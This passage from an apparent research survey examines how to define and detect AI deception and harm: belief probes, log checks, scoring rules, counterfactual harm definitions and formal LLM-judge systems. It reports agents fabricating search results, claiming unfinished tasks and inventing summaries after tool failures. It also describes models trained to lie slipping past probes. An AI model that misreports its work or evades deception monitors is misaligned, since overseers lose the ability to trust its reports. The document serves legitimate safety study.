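Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on their 13 models. Two were probes, one used the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions, and one was a language model that read the written reasoning. On models that had merely been told to lie, the first three had a typical accuracy of 81% to 85%, averaged over lies and honest answers. On the models trained to lie, their accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%, where guessing would score 50%. The language model that read the reasoning still scored 82%, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

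They also rechecked an earlier probe whose developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. After correcting an error in how the code set the threshold, they found that it caught 73%. Suppose such a probe monitored 100,000 answers, 100 of them deceptive. It would catch 73 deceptive answers and flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about 7% of the answers it flagged would be deceptive. The flags could help an auditor decide what to read first, but they could not establish that any particular answer was a lie.

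Some of these weaknesses may be fixable. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on text in many styles detected deception almost perfectly in styles not used in training. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for different kinds of deception, but in half of its 16 comparisons, the probe made for a given kind was not among the three best at detecting it.

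#### What would validate a belief probe

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements for saying that something inside a model represents its beliefs. It should be accurate, be coherent across related statements, work the same way across subjects, and be used by the model. Most of the tests above concern accuracy, and Jayabahu's result shows why accuracy alone isn't enough.

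Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe has found by altering it. Suppose a probe seems to locate the model's belief that its user is a woman, and researchers alter that part of the model so that the probe reads "man". If the probe has found the belief, the model should switch from "je suis allée" to "je suis allé" in its translations and change its other behaviour to match. If only its answer to a direct question about the user's gender changes, the probe has probably found something about how the model talks.

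A convincing validation would also need cases where the truth, the expected answer and the model's actual answer vary independently. Researchers would have to finalise the probe, then test it on kinds of lie not used in its training. Even then, the evidence would cover only beliefs that show up somewhere in the model's behaviour, because researchers have no other way to know the correct reading.

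Even a perfect probe for belief would not identify deception, because the first clause of Ward's definition depends on whether the model would have acted differently if the listener's decision had been guaranteed. Determining that requires knowing the model's goals or testing what it would do.

### Checking statements against records

When developers only need to know whether a model's statement is true, they often don't need to determine what the model believes. AI agents sometimes give false reports about their own work. Casademunt and colleagues mention that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 made up the results of a search and that OpenAI's o3 claimed to have finished tasks it had not done. If an agent reports that it ran a test suite and every test passed, a program can compare the report with a log of the agent's commands and their output.

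Claims about code and mathematics allow similar checks. A test can refute the claim that a function sorts every list, and a proof can establish it. A program can also check whether a quotation appears in the document a model cites.

A machine can label an agent's claims only if the log is complete and the agent cannot edit it. Someone also has to encode each claim, which is easier if the agent fills in a form with the number of tests it ran, passed and skipped than if it writes a paragraph. A form also helps expose claims that are true but misleading. An agent that ran and passed only one of 200 tests could truthfully write "Every test I ran passed", but on the form it would also have to report how many tests it ran, and a machine could check that number against the log.

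These labels show whether a report is true, but an agent that misreports its work may have made a mistake rather than lied. If it had just seen the correct output, a mistake is less likely but still possible. A developer can avoid judging what the agent believed by counting any report that contradicts the log as a violation. This is a stipulated definition, like the fifty-move rule in chess, and a program can apply it to every report.

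### Scoring forecasts

A scoring rule can give forecasters a reason to report what they believe, although nobody can check their forecasts when they make them, and a probability such as 70% is neither true nor false even after the outcome is known.

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability r that an event will happen. The Brier score is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the forecaster believes that the probability is p, the score they expect is

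p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster's report, r, doesn't affect the term p(1 − p). The term (r − p)² is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster expects the best score by reporting what they believe. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper.

If the penalty is the squared distance between the report and the outcome, a forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Some reasonable-looking rules reward exaggeration instead. If the penalty were the distance itself, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

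The Brier score rewards honest forecasts on average, but it doesn't show whether any single forecast was honest. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% but reports 90%. If it rains, exaggerating improves the score by 0.08, from 0.09 to 0.01 (lower is better). If it doesn't rain, exaggerating worsens the score by 0.32. When the true chance is 70%, exaggerating therefore improves the score on most occasions but worsens it on average. Over 100 independent events that each have a 70% chance, the exaggerator ends up with the worse total about 98% of the time.

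Even a long record doesn't prove dishonesty. If events that a forecaster rates at 90% happen only 70% of the time, the forecasts are badly calibrated, but the forecaster may have been overconfident and sincerely believed every one of them. The incentive works without anyone having to tell overconfident forecasters from dishonest ones.

Developers can use the same score to train a model on questions whose answers they know but the model doesn't. This encourages the model to report probabilities that match how often such events happen, given the information it has. It doesn't guarantee that the model will report its beliefs on questions that nobody will score. One example is whether the model has a hidden goal, which won't be settled on a known date as an election forecast will. The incentive can also fail if the model gains more from influencing its readers than from a good score.

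## Harm

Harm depends on a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, so a log can't show whether an agent harmed anyone, though it can show whether the agent's report was true. A surgeon who amputates a crushed leg harms a patient who would otherwise have walked again but saves one who would otherwise have died of infection, and the record of the operation could be the same in both cases.

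The European Commission's proposal for its AI Act refers to "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, according to *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), and the Commission reported that stakeholders wanted a definition. Philosophers had not agreed on one. Ben Bradley called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it. In 2022 two groups of researchers nevertheless published definitions exact enough for a program to apply.

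### Comparison with a default action

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from the account most philosophers of harm use, in which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Since "without it" could mean many things, they compare the action with a default action, such as giving a placebo. Whoever uses the definition has to specify the default.

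Suppose an agent takes action a in circumstances x, with outcome y. Let ā be the default action, y* an outcome it might have produced, and U the person's utility, a number for how well off she is. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = sum over y* of P(ā would have led to y*, given a, x and y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

An outcome that the default might have produced counts toward the harm only if it would have been better for her than what happened. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit.

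Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Under either treatment, 20% of patients die, yet Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

The formula explains this preference. The default is "no treatment", and survival has utility 1 and death 0. Under treatment 1, the 200 who die are people on whom the drug had no effect, so they would have died anyway and the harm is zero. Under treatment 2, the allergy is independent of whether a patient would have recovered untreated, so 100 of the 200 who die would have lived, and the expected harm is 0.1. Treatment 2 also saves 400 people who would have died untreated, 100 more than treatment 1, which exactly offsets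 the 100 deaths of people who would have lived.

A clinical trial could not reveal the difference, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Treatment 2 would harm nobody if the allergy affected only people whom the disease would have killed, but 200 in 1,000 if it affected only people who would have recovered without treatment. In both cases, 50% would recover without treatment and 80% with it. The figure of 100 comes from assuming that the allergy and natural recovery are independent.

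To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λh from the utility it maximises, where λ sets how strongly harm counts. Any positive λ favours treatment 1. They tried this on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from trial data. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. By accepting a 2% smaller effect, a doctor could reduce expected harm by 90%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how individual patients respond, which couldn't be checked in the trials.

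Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. Richens and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant managing an investment with a very uncertain return. The assistant can multiply the investment, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to the return whatever the market does. In this example, an assistant that dislikes variance never chooses the extra $10. If it dislikes variance enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats swings in the market as though it had caused them. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant takes the $10.

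Giving deaths under treatment 2 a larger penalty avoids the need for counterfactuals as long as the treatments behave as described. But Richens and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that for any fixed way of scoring actions and outcomes, there is some change in the environment after which the best-scoring policy does needless harm, even if the agent retrains. Harm is "needless" if another action would have done less harm with at least as much expected utility. The theorem does not show that such changes are common.

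Later work has dropped the fixed default. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares any two actions. It takes the one that is better on average and defines its harm rate as the share of people who do worse under it than under the other. For treatment 2 compared with no treatment, the harm rate is again 10%.

### Comparison with a default level of well-being

The definition by Beckers and colleagues uses a default utility instead of a default action. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

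1. The person ends up worse off than the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The test for causation replaces the action with the alternative in a causal model, and may hold other facts as they actually were. The second condition is met if this leads to a better outcome. "Strict harm" also requires that the alternative leave the person no worse off when no other facts are held fixed.

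*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) turns this into an amount. The harm is the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower, minus the utility of the actual outcome. Suppose a diner has a $100 bill at a restaurant where people normally tip 20%, but has only $5 in cash to tip with and can't get more. Leaving $5 does the waiter no harm. Leaving $1 does $4 worth of harm, not $19, because the diner could not have left more than $5. A diner with $30 who leaves the normal $20 does no harm, although the waiter would prefer $30.

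Under this definition, with being cured as the default, treatment 2 harms 200 in 1,000 people, because it causes every death from an allergic reaction, including those of people the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 harms 160, because 200 people die under it and treatment 2 would have cured 160 of them. Under the same assumptions, if a doctor treats nobody, 500 people die, and at least one of the treatments would have cured 460 of them.

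| Per 1,000 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 460 | 160 | 200 |

Beckers and colleagues object to assigning zero harm to no treatment, because a doctor could then avoid all harm by letting half the patients die. This is a good objection to minimising harm alone, but a weaker one to the rule that Richens and colleagues propose, which also counts utility. Under that rule, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the doctor withholds treatment 2 only if λ is above 3.

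Richens and colleagues object in turn to the 160. People usually measure a medicine's harm against a placebo. If a drug works less well for some patients than another would, they call it less effective for those patients, not harmful. Both objections seem fair, because the definitions suit different questions. A drug regulator wants to know what a medicine does to people who take it, while a patient's family may want to know whether the doctor should have chosen a different one.

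### Three hard cases

#### Failing to help

Bradley thought a definition of harm had to deal with two problems in particular, one of which is distinguishing harm from a mere failure to help. Suppose Alice considers giving Bob her golf clubs and decides to keep them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say she harmed him.

Both definitions can imply that Alice does not harm Bob by keeping the clubs. If the default action is to keep them, Alice did that, and the formula gives zero harm. If the default utility is Bob's well-being without clubs, he hasn't fallen below it. Both can also imply the opposite when that seems right. If Alice works in a shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that he gets them, and she harms him by keeping them. Beckers and colleagues similarly argue that leaving a waiter no tip is a harm in the United States but not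 in countries where nobody expects one.

In each case, someone decided what Bob or the waiter could expect before applying the definition. The definition turns that decision into a label but does not justify it.

A default utility can also misclassify harm when two people affect the same outcome. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who doesn't know this, keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. Eve clearly harms Bob, so the default utility must be higher than his well-being after the robbery. But then Alice also counts as harming him, because giving him a club would have prevented the robbery. Default actions avoid this problem because Eve's default can be not robbing Bob, while Alice's can be keeping her clubs.

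#### Harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so if we only compare what happened with what would have happened had Alice not stolen them, we conclude that she didn't harm him, which seems wrong.

Both groups solve this by holding fixed the fact that Eve didn't steal the clubs. If Alice hadn't stolen them either, Bob would still have them, so she harmed him. Beckers and colleagues include this step in their test for causation. Richens and colleagues leave it to the user, who decides which causal paths to count and here ignores the one by which Alice's theft affects Eve.

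Neither approach works everywhere. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing paths gives users too much freedom to produce the verdict they want. Richens and colleagues answer with two stories that have the same causal structure. In one, a thief takes $1 from a man, which prevents another thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Many people would say the thief did harm and the shooter didn't. A definition based only on causal structure must treat both alike, and the one by Beckers and colleagues classifies both as harm but not strict harm.

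Holding facts fixed can also put the blame on the wrong person. For example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. One will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot the soldier if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have if the officer had attempted a rescue. But if one holds fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having harmed him. Richens and colleagues would compare the officer's choice with a rescue and find no harm, because the soldier dies either way.

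#### A disputed baseline

Bob is riding in a self-driving car when it detects a stationary vehicle that it would hit in 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence without alerting him. The crash injures Bob slightly, but hitting the vehicle would have injured him badly. Bob says he could have steered around the vehicle if the car had alerted him.

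Let being unhurt have utility 1, the slight injury 0.5 and the severe injury 0. If the default action is to do nothing, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives a benefit of 0.5 and no harm. If the default is instead to alert Bob, and he is right about his driving, the formula gives a harm of 0.5.

Beckers and colleagues take being unhurt as the default level and find that the car harmed Bob. Whether it strictly harmed him depends on which options the model includes. The car didn't strictly harm him if it could only hit the fence or do nothing, because doing nothing would have been worse, but it did if it could also have alerted him. They say their analysis is meant only to locate the dispute, not to resolve it. That is useful because a court can more easily investigate whether a driver could react in 8 seconds than whether "harm" is the right word.

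Other disputes are harder to turn into questions of fact. Suppose an AI system that is more accurate than doctors overall misses a tumour that a doctor would have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what would have happened under a doctor, while the hospital compares it only with outcomes possible under its policy of using the AI. They may agree on every fact and still disagree about which baseline to use.

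### What people have to supply

Once somebody has filled in the inputs, a program can apply either definition without further judgement. The inputs are substantial:

| Input | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | How actions, circumstances and hidden factors produce outcomes | The same, including every alternative that was open |
| Utility | How good each outcome is for the person | The same |
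| Default | An action or policy | A level of well-being |
| Other choices | Which causal paths to count | None, but the choice of variables can change the verdict |

The causal model is often the hardest to get. Observing what a capable AI system does may not be enough to obtain it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that behaviour alone doesn't reveal how harmful an AI believes its decisions to be, or what it would choose in new situations. In one of the paper's examples, a medical AI knows exactly how two treatments affect patients and their blood pressure. Two internal models fit all of this data equally well, but they favour different treatments for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has altered. On a scale where outcomes run from 0 to 1, the AI's estimate of one treatment's advantage over the other could lie anywhere between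 −0.4 and 0.8.

Deciding whether an action did harm can also take too long to compute. Beckers and colleagues prove that the problem is at least as hard as satisfiability under their definition, so the time needed may grow exponentially with the number of variables. They expect real cases to have few variables. Richens and colleagues reply that even their model of drug doses has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, which nobody can check one by one.

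Decisions that affect many people also require choosing how to add up harm. A policy that is certain to harm one person has the same expected harm as one that gives each of a thousand people a one in a thousand chance of the same harm, but many people find the first policy worse. *Quantifying Harm* suggests a penalty when a policy harms an identified group much more than everyone else. Somebody then has to list the groups and set the size of the penalty.

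### The claim that harm can never be fully defined

Many people who test AI systems rely on human judgement instead of defining harm. *SEAM* (2026), a test for agents that operate a computer through its screens, counts an action as harmful if a careful human reader would judge that it harms the person it is done for. No single screen reveals the danger. One page might list a child's nut allergy, another the ingredients of a cake, and a third might show that the cake is for that child. Each task also has a safe version that differs in one fact about the object, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything.

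Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification could ever capture such a standard completely. The argument uses information theory. Let O be the true labels, "harmful" or "not harmful", and let I be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the label of a random case is. If half of all cases are harmful, it is one bit. The mutual information I(O;I) is the part of that uncertainty that the specification removes. Young then reasons as follows:

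1. The true labels are external to the specification, so they contain information that the specification lacks.
2. A perfect specification would determine every true label, which means that I(O;I) would equal H(O).
3. Therefore I(O;I) is less than H(O), and no specification is perfect.

Young's argument works only if its first premise already assumes the conclusion. If "external" means only that the labels don't depend on the specification, the specification may still contain information about them. Whether a number is prime doesn't depend on any program, yet a short program can label every number correctly. If "external" means that the labels contain something the specification lacks, the premise assumes what Young set out to prove.

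Young also argues from ambiguity. People use "harm" to mean different things, such as injury, distress or financial loss, and Young calls the spread of these meanings semantic entropy. Young infers that a specification must fall short because this entropy is above zero. But entropy measures how much there is to capture, which doesn't show that any of it is out of reach. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and anyone who sees the coin can record the result perfectly.

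Young proposes to estimate H(O) from how much people disagree about labels, which is a different quantity. If everyone agrees that exactly 500 of 1,000 cases are harmful, H(O) is one bit and there is no disagreement. Disagreement is still a problem for anyone writing a definition. In Young's example, a hospital must choose between treating one severely injured patient and five with moderate injuries, and people who want to minimise harm may choose differently. But if there is no single correct answer, their disagreement doesn't show that a specification has left one out.

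Young concedes that others could challenge the assumptions about external reference. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) repeats the conclusion and recommends physical limits on AI systems that hold whatever the software does. Such limits might be wise even though the argument for them fails.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives a better reason for doubt. Human values differ between groups, conflict with each other and change over time, partly because of AI systems themselves. People who talk to AI systems every day might come to accept machines making decisions that they would object to now. So somebody has to choose whose idea of harm to define and revise the definition later. This doesn't rule out a definition that fits one community's judgements at one time, and Großmann accepts that people can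 specify narrow targets.

#### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in the 1940s that most concepts about the physical world have "open texture". Suppose an animal looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to an enormous size, or comes back to life after dying. The way people have used the word "cat" doesn't determine whether this animal is one. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly bans cars, but it may be unclear whether it bans roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and don't know exactly what they want until they have to choose in a case they didn't foresee.

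The argument is that people fix the meaning of a word using the cases they know or can imagine. The world can produce cases that differ from these in ways nobody thought of, so for some of them, earlier usage doesn't determine whether the word applies.

Unlike Young's argument, this one doesn't assume its conclusion. Its first two steps are claims about language and foresight that could be false, as they are for prime numbers, whose definition covers every whole number in advance. They are plausible for harm. People who settled on the meaning of "harm" a century ago had no reason to consider, for example, whether a company harms a lonely user by changing the personality of a chatbot the user has come to love.

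Open texture is a good reason to let people revise a formal definition, but it doesn't prove that every definition is wrong. A formal definition labels even cases that nobody foresaw. If earlier usage doesn't settle such a case, the label can't contradict that usage. The label may still be a bad one, because the people who wrote the definition never considered the case.

#### Whether evaluative concepts have a descriptive pattern

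John McDowell raised a deeper doubt in 1981. People group actions as cruel or kind because they care about certain things. McDowell argued that an outsider who didn't share or understand those concerns might be unable to predict how people would apply those words to a new case, however carefully the outsider described the old ones. The actions might share nothing that purely descriptive words could express. Philosophers call this thesis "shapelessness". It is somewhat plausible for harm, since a broken arm, a leaked diary and a false rumour have little in common physically.

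If the thesis were true, no purely descriptive definition could be faithful. But the case for it depends on the outsider's failure, and anyone who believes there is a descriptive pattern will expect a sufficiently clever outsider to find it. McDowell gives good reason not to assume that a pattern exists, but he doesn't show that there is none.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 with an argument about learning. Most philosophers accept that if two actions are alike in every descriptive respect, either both are cruel or neither is. So one could in principle list full descriptions of all the cruel actions, although the list might be infinite. People learn the word from a small number of examples and then largely agree about new ones. That agreement would be inexplicable if the actions on the list had nothing in common, so there must be a pattern that people pick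 up, even if they can't state it.

A defender of McDowell can say that learners acquire a shared sensitivity through their upbringing, as they do with humour, and that funny remarks have nothing in common except that people with this sensitivity find them funny. But "tends to amuse people with this upbringing" is itself a description, and researchers could test whether a remark fits it.

The reply rebuts the claim that there is no pattern at all, but it doesn't show that anyone could write the pattern down. A neural network trained on human judgements may predict new ones well, which is evidence of a pattern, but the network stores it in billions of numbers that nobody can read as a definition. Where people's judgements diverge, the argument from learning gives no reason to expect a pattern.

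### Definitions made by decision

Regulators seldom wait for philosophers to agree. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, allows workers to spend eight hours a day in noise of 90 decibels and halves the time for every additional 5 decibels:

permitted hours = 8 / 2^((level − 90)/5)

The limit for workplace noise at 95 decibels is four hours. Because this limit is a stipulated definition, a sound meter and a clock are enough to label any shift as within the limit or over it, and nobody has to judge whether the noise harmed a particular worker.

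Noise within a recommended limit can still cause harm. NIOSH, the federal institute that researches workplace safety, recommends a limit of 85 decibels for eight hours and halves the time for every additional 3 decibels, which allows about 48 minutes at 95 decibels. It estimated that a working lifetime at 85 decibels causes significant hearing loss in 8% of workers, compared with about 25% at 90. Whoever sets the limit is therefore deciding how much hearing loss to accept, but people who see only the meter's readings can't tell that anyone made this choice.

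Welfare rules written as code can cause another kind of harm. Britain's Universal Credit calculates a claimant's benefit from the wages received in each monthly period. The first part of the wages, the work allowance, doesn't reduce the benefit. Some claimants were paid at the end of the month, and their employers paid them early when payday fell on a weekend. The system then recorded two wages in one period and none in the next, so the second period's work allowance went unused.

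Suppose the allowance is £200, each pound above it reduces the benefit by 63 pence, and a woman earns £800 a month. Over two normal months she loses 2 × 0.63 × £600 = £756 in benefit. If both wages fall in one period because a weekend moved her payday, she loses 0.63 × £1,400 = £882, which is £126 more. The software applied the rule as the government understood it. A caseworker with some discretion could have corrected the result on the first day. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government's refusal to fix the problem was irrational. Hart had described this kind of failure, in which drafters settle a case they hadn't thought of.

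Writing rules as code can also expose mistakes. When researchers translated French family benefit rules into Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, they found a bug in the official implementation. Exact rules also make decisions easier to predict and challenge, and officials can't apply them more harshly to people they dislike.

Developers can stipulate definitions for AI agents in the same way. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing actions that have side effects. An action has a side effect if, compared with doing nothing, it changes at least one item on an agreed list and the agent can't undo the change by itself within agreed limits on time and cost. The price depends on how the action compares with a safer default action. The contract fixes this default in advance, so an operator can't switch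 to a more convenient one after seeing the price. This prevents the kind of dispute that Bob has with the car's manufacturer, but damage to anything not on the list doesn't count as a side effect under the contract.

#### Predefined harmful states

Even a complete list of harmful states doesn't let a machine label every program. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, call a program harmful if it ever enters a state on such a list. They consider an AI system that checks programs and answers "harmless", "harmful" or "don't know". The checker always finishes and never enters a harmful state itself. It is accurate, meaning it never gives a wrong label, and trusted, meaning people assume it is accurate.

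A program like the one in the halting-problem argument could run the checker on the program's own text, enter a harmful state if the answer is "harmless", and otherwise stop. Either verdict would be wrong, so an accurate checker has to answer "don't know". The program then stops, so it is harmless. Anyone who trusts the checker to be accurate can follow this reasoning and label the program correctly, but the checker cannot.

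The human proof depends on assuming that the checker is accurate, so this result doesn't show that people reason better than machines in general. A second checker given the same assumption about the first could label this program, though it would fail on a similar program written about itself. Panigrahy and Sharan also stress that this is a worst-case result, and that such a checker could still label a vast number of other programs. An operator who runs only programs labeled "harmless" won't run a harmful one because of a missing label, but will turn away some harmless programs, including this one.

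## Combining formal rules with human or model judgement

A customer might tell an AI agent to keep a trip under $800 and to book a hotel in a safe area. A program can add up the prices, but deciding which areas are safe takes judgement. In several recent systems, a person or a language model judges the parts of the requirements that nobody has defined exactly, and a program handles the rest.

### FormalJudge

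Developers often check an agent's work by showing a language model the record of its actions and asking for a verdict. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, split this job into four steps:

1. A language model breaks the requirement into small facts, most of them yes-or-no questions about the record.
2. A program reads off facts that the record stores in a fixed format, such as prices and dates. The model answers the remaining questions one at a time, seeing only the relevant part of the record.
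3. The model writes a rule that combines the facts, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.
4. Z3, a solver that handles arithmetic as well as true-or-false variables, works out whether the facts satisfy the rule.

In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that if they fly, the hotel stay must start on the day they arrive. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The $750 total is within the budget, but the solver rejects the bookings because the date rule requires check-in to be no earlier than arrival if the user flies.

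The rule is wrong even though it gives the right verdict here. It would also accept a hotel stay that starts on 20 March, which would leave the user without a room for four nights. The solver can't detect this mistake because its input doesn't include the user's request, only the rule.

Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on records from seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. Agent-SafetyBench tests for unsafe actions, such as clicking a link in a scam email. In VitaBench, agents order food and book travel under many constraints. In Deceivers, the agent's tools sometimes fail, and the question is whether it admits this or invents a result. These are the average accuracies across the seven agents:

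| Benchmark | Model judge alone | Model judge that writes a Python check | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| VitaBench | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Deceivers | 65% | 75% | 94% |

The paper puts the average gain over model judges at 16.6%. (Measured against the first column of the table, it is about 18 percentage points.)

Zhou and colleagues attribute FormalJudge's lead over the Python checks to the greater rigour of formal proof. This is doubtful, because once the facts are fixed, a formula such as "A and B and not C" has the same value in Python as in Dafny. FormalJudge also asks the model narrower questions, which alone could explain the lead. Researchers could test this by feeding the model's answers to those questions into an ordinary Python formula.

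#### Detecting deception by larger models

One rule for Deceivers labels an agent deceptive if a tool failed and the agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the failure. In one case, an agent asked to summarise a PDF about media ethics got only an error message, but wrote a detailed memo as if it had read the file. The plain model judge missed this, but FormalJudge labelled the agent deceptive.

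A small model can apply this rule to a much larger one, because spotting an error message takes little skill, even when the memo is convincing. With FormalJudge, a 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents more than 90% of the time. The accuracy of ordinary model judges fell from 78–85% on the smallest agents to 62–71% on the largest.

The rule leaves out belief and intention, which definitions of deception usually include. It can also mislabel honest work. Suppose an agent mistypes a file name, gets an error, then finds the right file and answers correctly without mentioning the mistake. All three conditions hold, so the rule labels the agent deceptive. The honest examples in the benchmark come from runs with working tools, so they would rarely expose this problem.

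#### Reference labels from other models

At least some of the reference labels used to calculate accuracy came from models. According to the paper's main text, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each judged every record three times, and the majority verdict became the label. If so, "accuracy" means agreement with the majority verdict of these models, one of which was also the judge being tested.

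The appendix gives a different account for all three benchmarks. For Agent-SafetyBench, the researchers used the benchmark's own notes on each task's risks and whether an agent should refuse it, and three models voted only on ambiguous cases. Claude alone labelled the VitaBench actions. In Deceivers, the researchers broke the tools in some runs and expected a label of deceptive if the agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the failure. FormalJudge's rule uses almost the same condition, which probably explains part of its 94%.

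The formal rules also contain policy choices. In one case, a user told an agent to send a customer list to an outside marketing agency, and the agent did. FormalJudge labelled this unsafe because the agent hadn't warned the user or asked for confirmation first. Some companies would want that extra step, while others would consider the instruction sufficient.

#### Using the verdicts as feedback

Zhou and colleagues also showed agents the rule they had broken and let them try again. After three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 70.7% to 99.8% on Agent-SafetyBench, while a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 30.8% to only 49.4%. Precise feedback helps a capable agent, but the agent could also learn to satisfy the wording of a flawed rule, much as coding models overfit to tests they can see.

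### How errors add up

The solver combines the facts without error, but a wrong fact can still produce a wrong verdict. Suppose an agent has met all ten of its requirements, and a model judges each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten judgements are correct is

0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

The system would therefore reject about 18% of agents that had done nothing wrong. With twenty requirements, it would reject about 33%. To lower the rate for ten requirements to 2%, the model would have to judge each requirement correctly 99.8% of the time.

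Missed violations are much rarer. If an agent breaks exactly one of the ten requirements, the system approves its work only if the model gets that requirement wrong and the other nine right. The chance of this is 0.02 × 0.98^9, or about 1.7%. A rule that flags an agent for any one of several forms of deception behaves the same way, because each extra form gives the model another chance to raise a false alarm.

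If the errors were random, asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would cut the chance of a wrong answer from 2% to about 0.12%, and all ten answers would be correct 98.8% of the time. But a model that misunderstands a question will probably misunderstand it all three times, so it is safer to have a program read as many facts as possible directly from the record, as FormalJudge does with prices and dates.

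### Rubrics and written policies

Most developers don't break a policy into separate facts. They give a model the whole policy, or a rubric that lists criteria for a good answer, and ask for a verdict. Studies of these judges usually report how often they agree, corrected for chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when judges agree completely and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Two judges who each approve 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. If two judges with the same approval rates agree 90% of the time, their kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44.

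In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three leading models judge whether 5,000 answers complied with OpenAI's model spec, a public document about how its models should behave. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and kappa for all three was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the answers as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36%. The researchers had written the requests to force a choice between competing values, so agreement on ordinary requests is probably higher.

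People don't necessarily agree with each other more than they agree with model judges. For *SpecEval* (2025), three human raters judged 60 answers against the same document. On average, each rater agreed with the model judges at least as well as with the other two raters.

Agreement between judges depends heavily on what they assess. In *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025), three model judges had a kappa of 0.90 on whether answers obeyed explicit constraints but only 0.25 on whether their meaning was accurate. The same judges made both assessments, so their general ability can't explain the gap.

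#### Disagreement caused by the wording

Zhang and colleagues found that most of the judge disagreements they examined came from different readings of the document. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote one. The judge o3 approved because the curriculum contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories was itself inaccurate. Both judges read the answer correctly, but the document didn't make clear whether an omission can make an answer inaccurate.

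Human experts can also agree on what is wrong with an answer but disagree on its mark when the rules don't cover it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that three examiners and three models marked. All six identified the same missing legal citation. One examiner marked the answer strictly, the other two put it in a higher band, and the models' marks fell in a band in between. The marking regulations don't cover such an answer, so a benchmark that treats one examiner's mark as correct would count a defensible reading as an error.

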